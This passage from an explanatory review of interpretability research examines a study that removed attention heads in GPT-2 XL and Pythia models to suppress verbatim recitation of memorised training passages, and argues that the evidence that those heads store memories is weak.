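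A fairer comparison would apply the same scoring method to heads and neurons in the same models, on the same 46 tasks. Han and colleagues used a method that also works for heads, but they applied it only to neurons.

### Memorised text has no small set of heads

Language models sometimes recite passages from their training data word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) found in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* that removing attention heads greatly reduces this recitation, and that removing different sets of heads can have this effect.

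They chose which heads to remove using an algorithm that learned an on-off switch for every head. It was designed to switch off as many as possible without making the model worse at predicting text. One version used Wikipedia articles (WikiText), and another used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They then gave the models 32 tokens from memorised passages and counted how often the models reproduced the next 32 exactly.

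| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages recited by the intact model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Heads removed using WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Passages still recited | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Heads removed using LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 249 of 1,024 | 244 of 1,024 |
| Passages still recited | 1,133 | 6,995 | 7,222 |
| Passages recited with random heads removed (same number as for WikiText) | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

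The WikiText and LAMBADA sets differ, but the paper does not report how many heads they share. In GPT-2 XL they must share at least 87, because their sizes add up to 1,287 and the model has only 1,200 heads.

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well, but it made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, *perplexity* on WikiText rose from 10.1 to 146.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Removing the same number of heads chosen using WikiText lowered perplexity slightly, to 9.2.

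Removing the chosen heads therefore produced a single dissociation, in which the model mostly failed to recite memorised passages but could still predict ordinary text. This is weak evidence that those heads store the passages, because the algorithm chose heads whose removal would spare prediction, and removing random heads disrupted recitation just as much.

Exact recitation is also unusually fragile. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce 32 tokens without error about 72% of the time. At 95% per token, that falls to about 19%. A small loss of accuracy that would barely affect ordinary prediction can therefore stop most recitation, whichever heads were removed to cause it.
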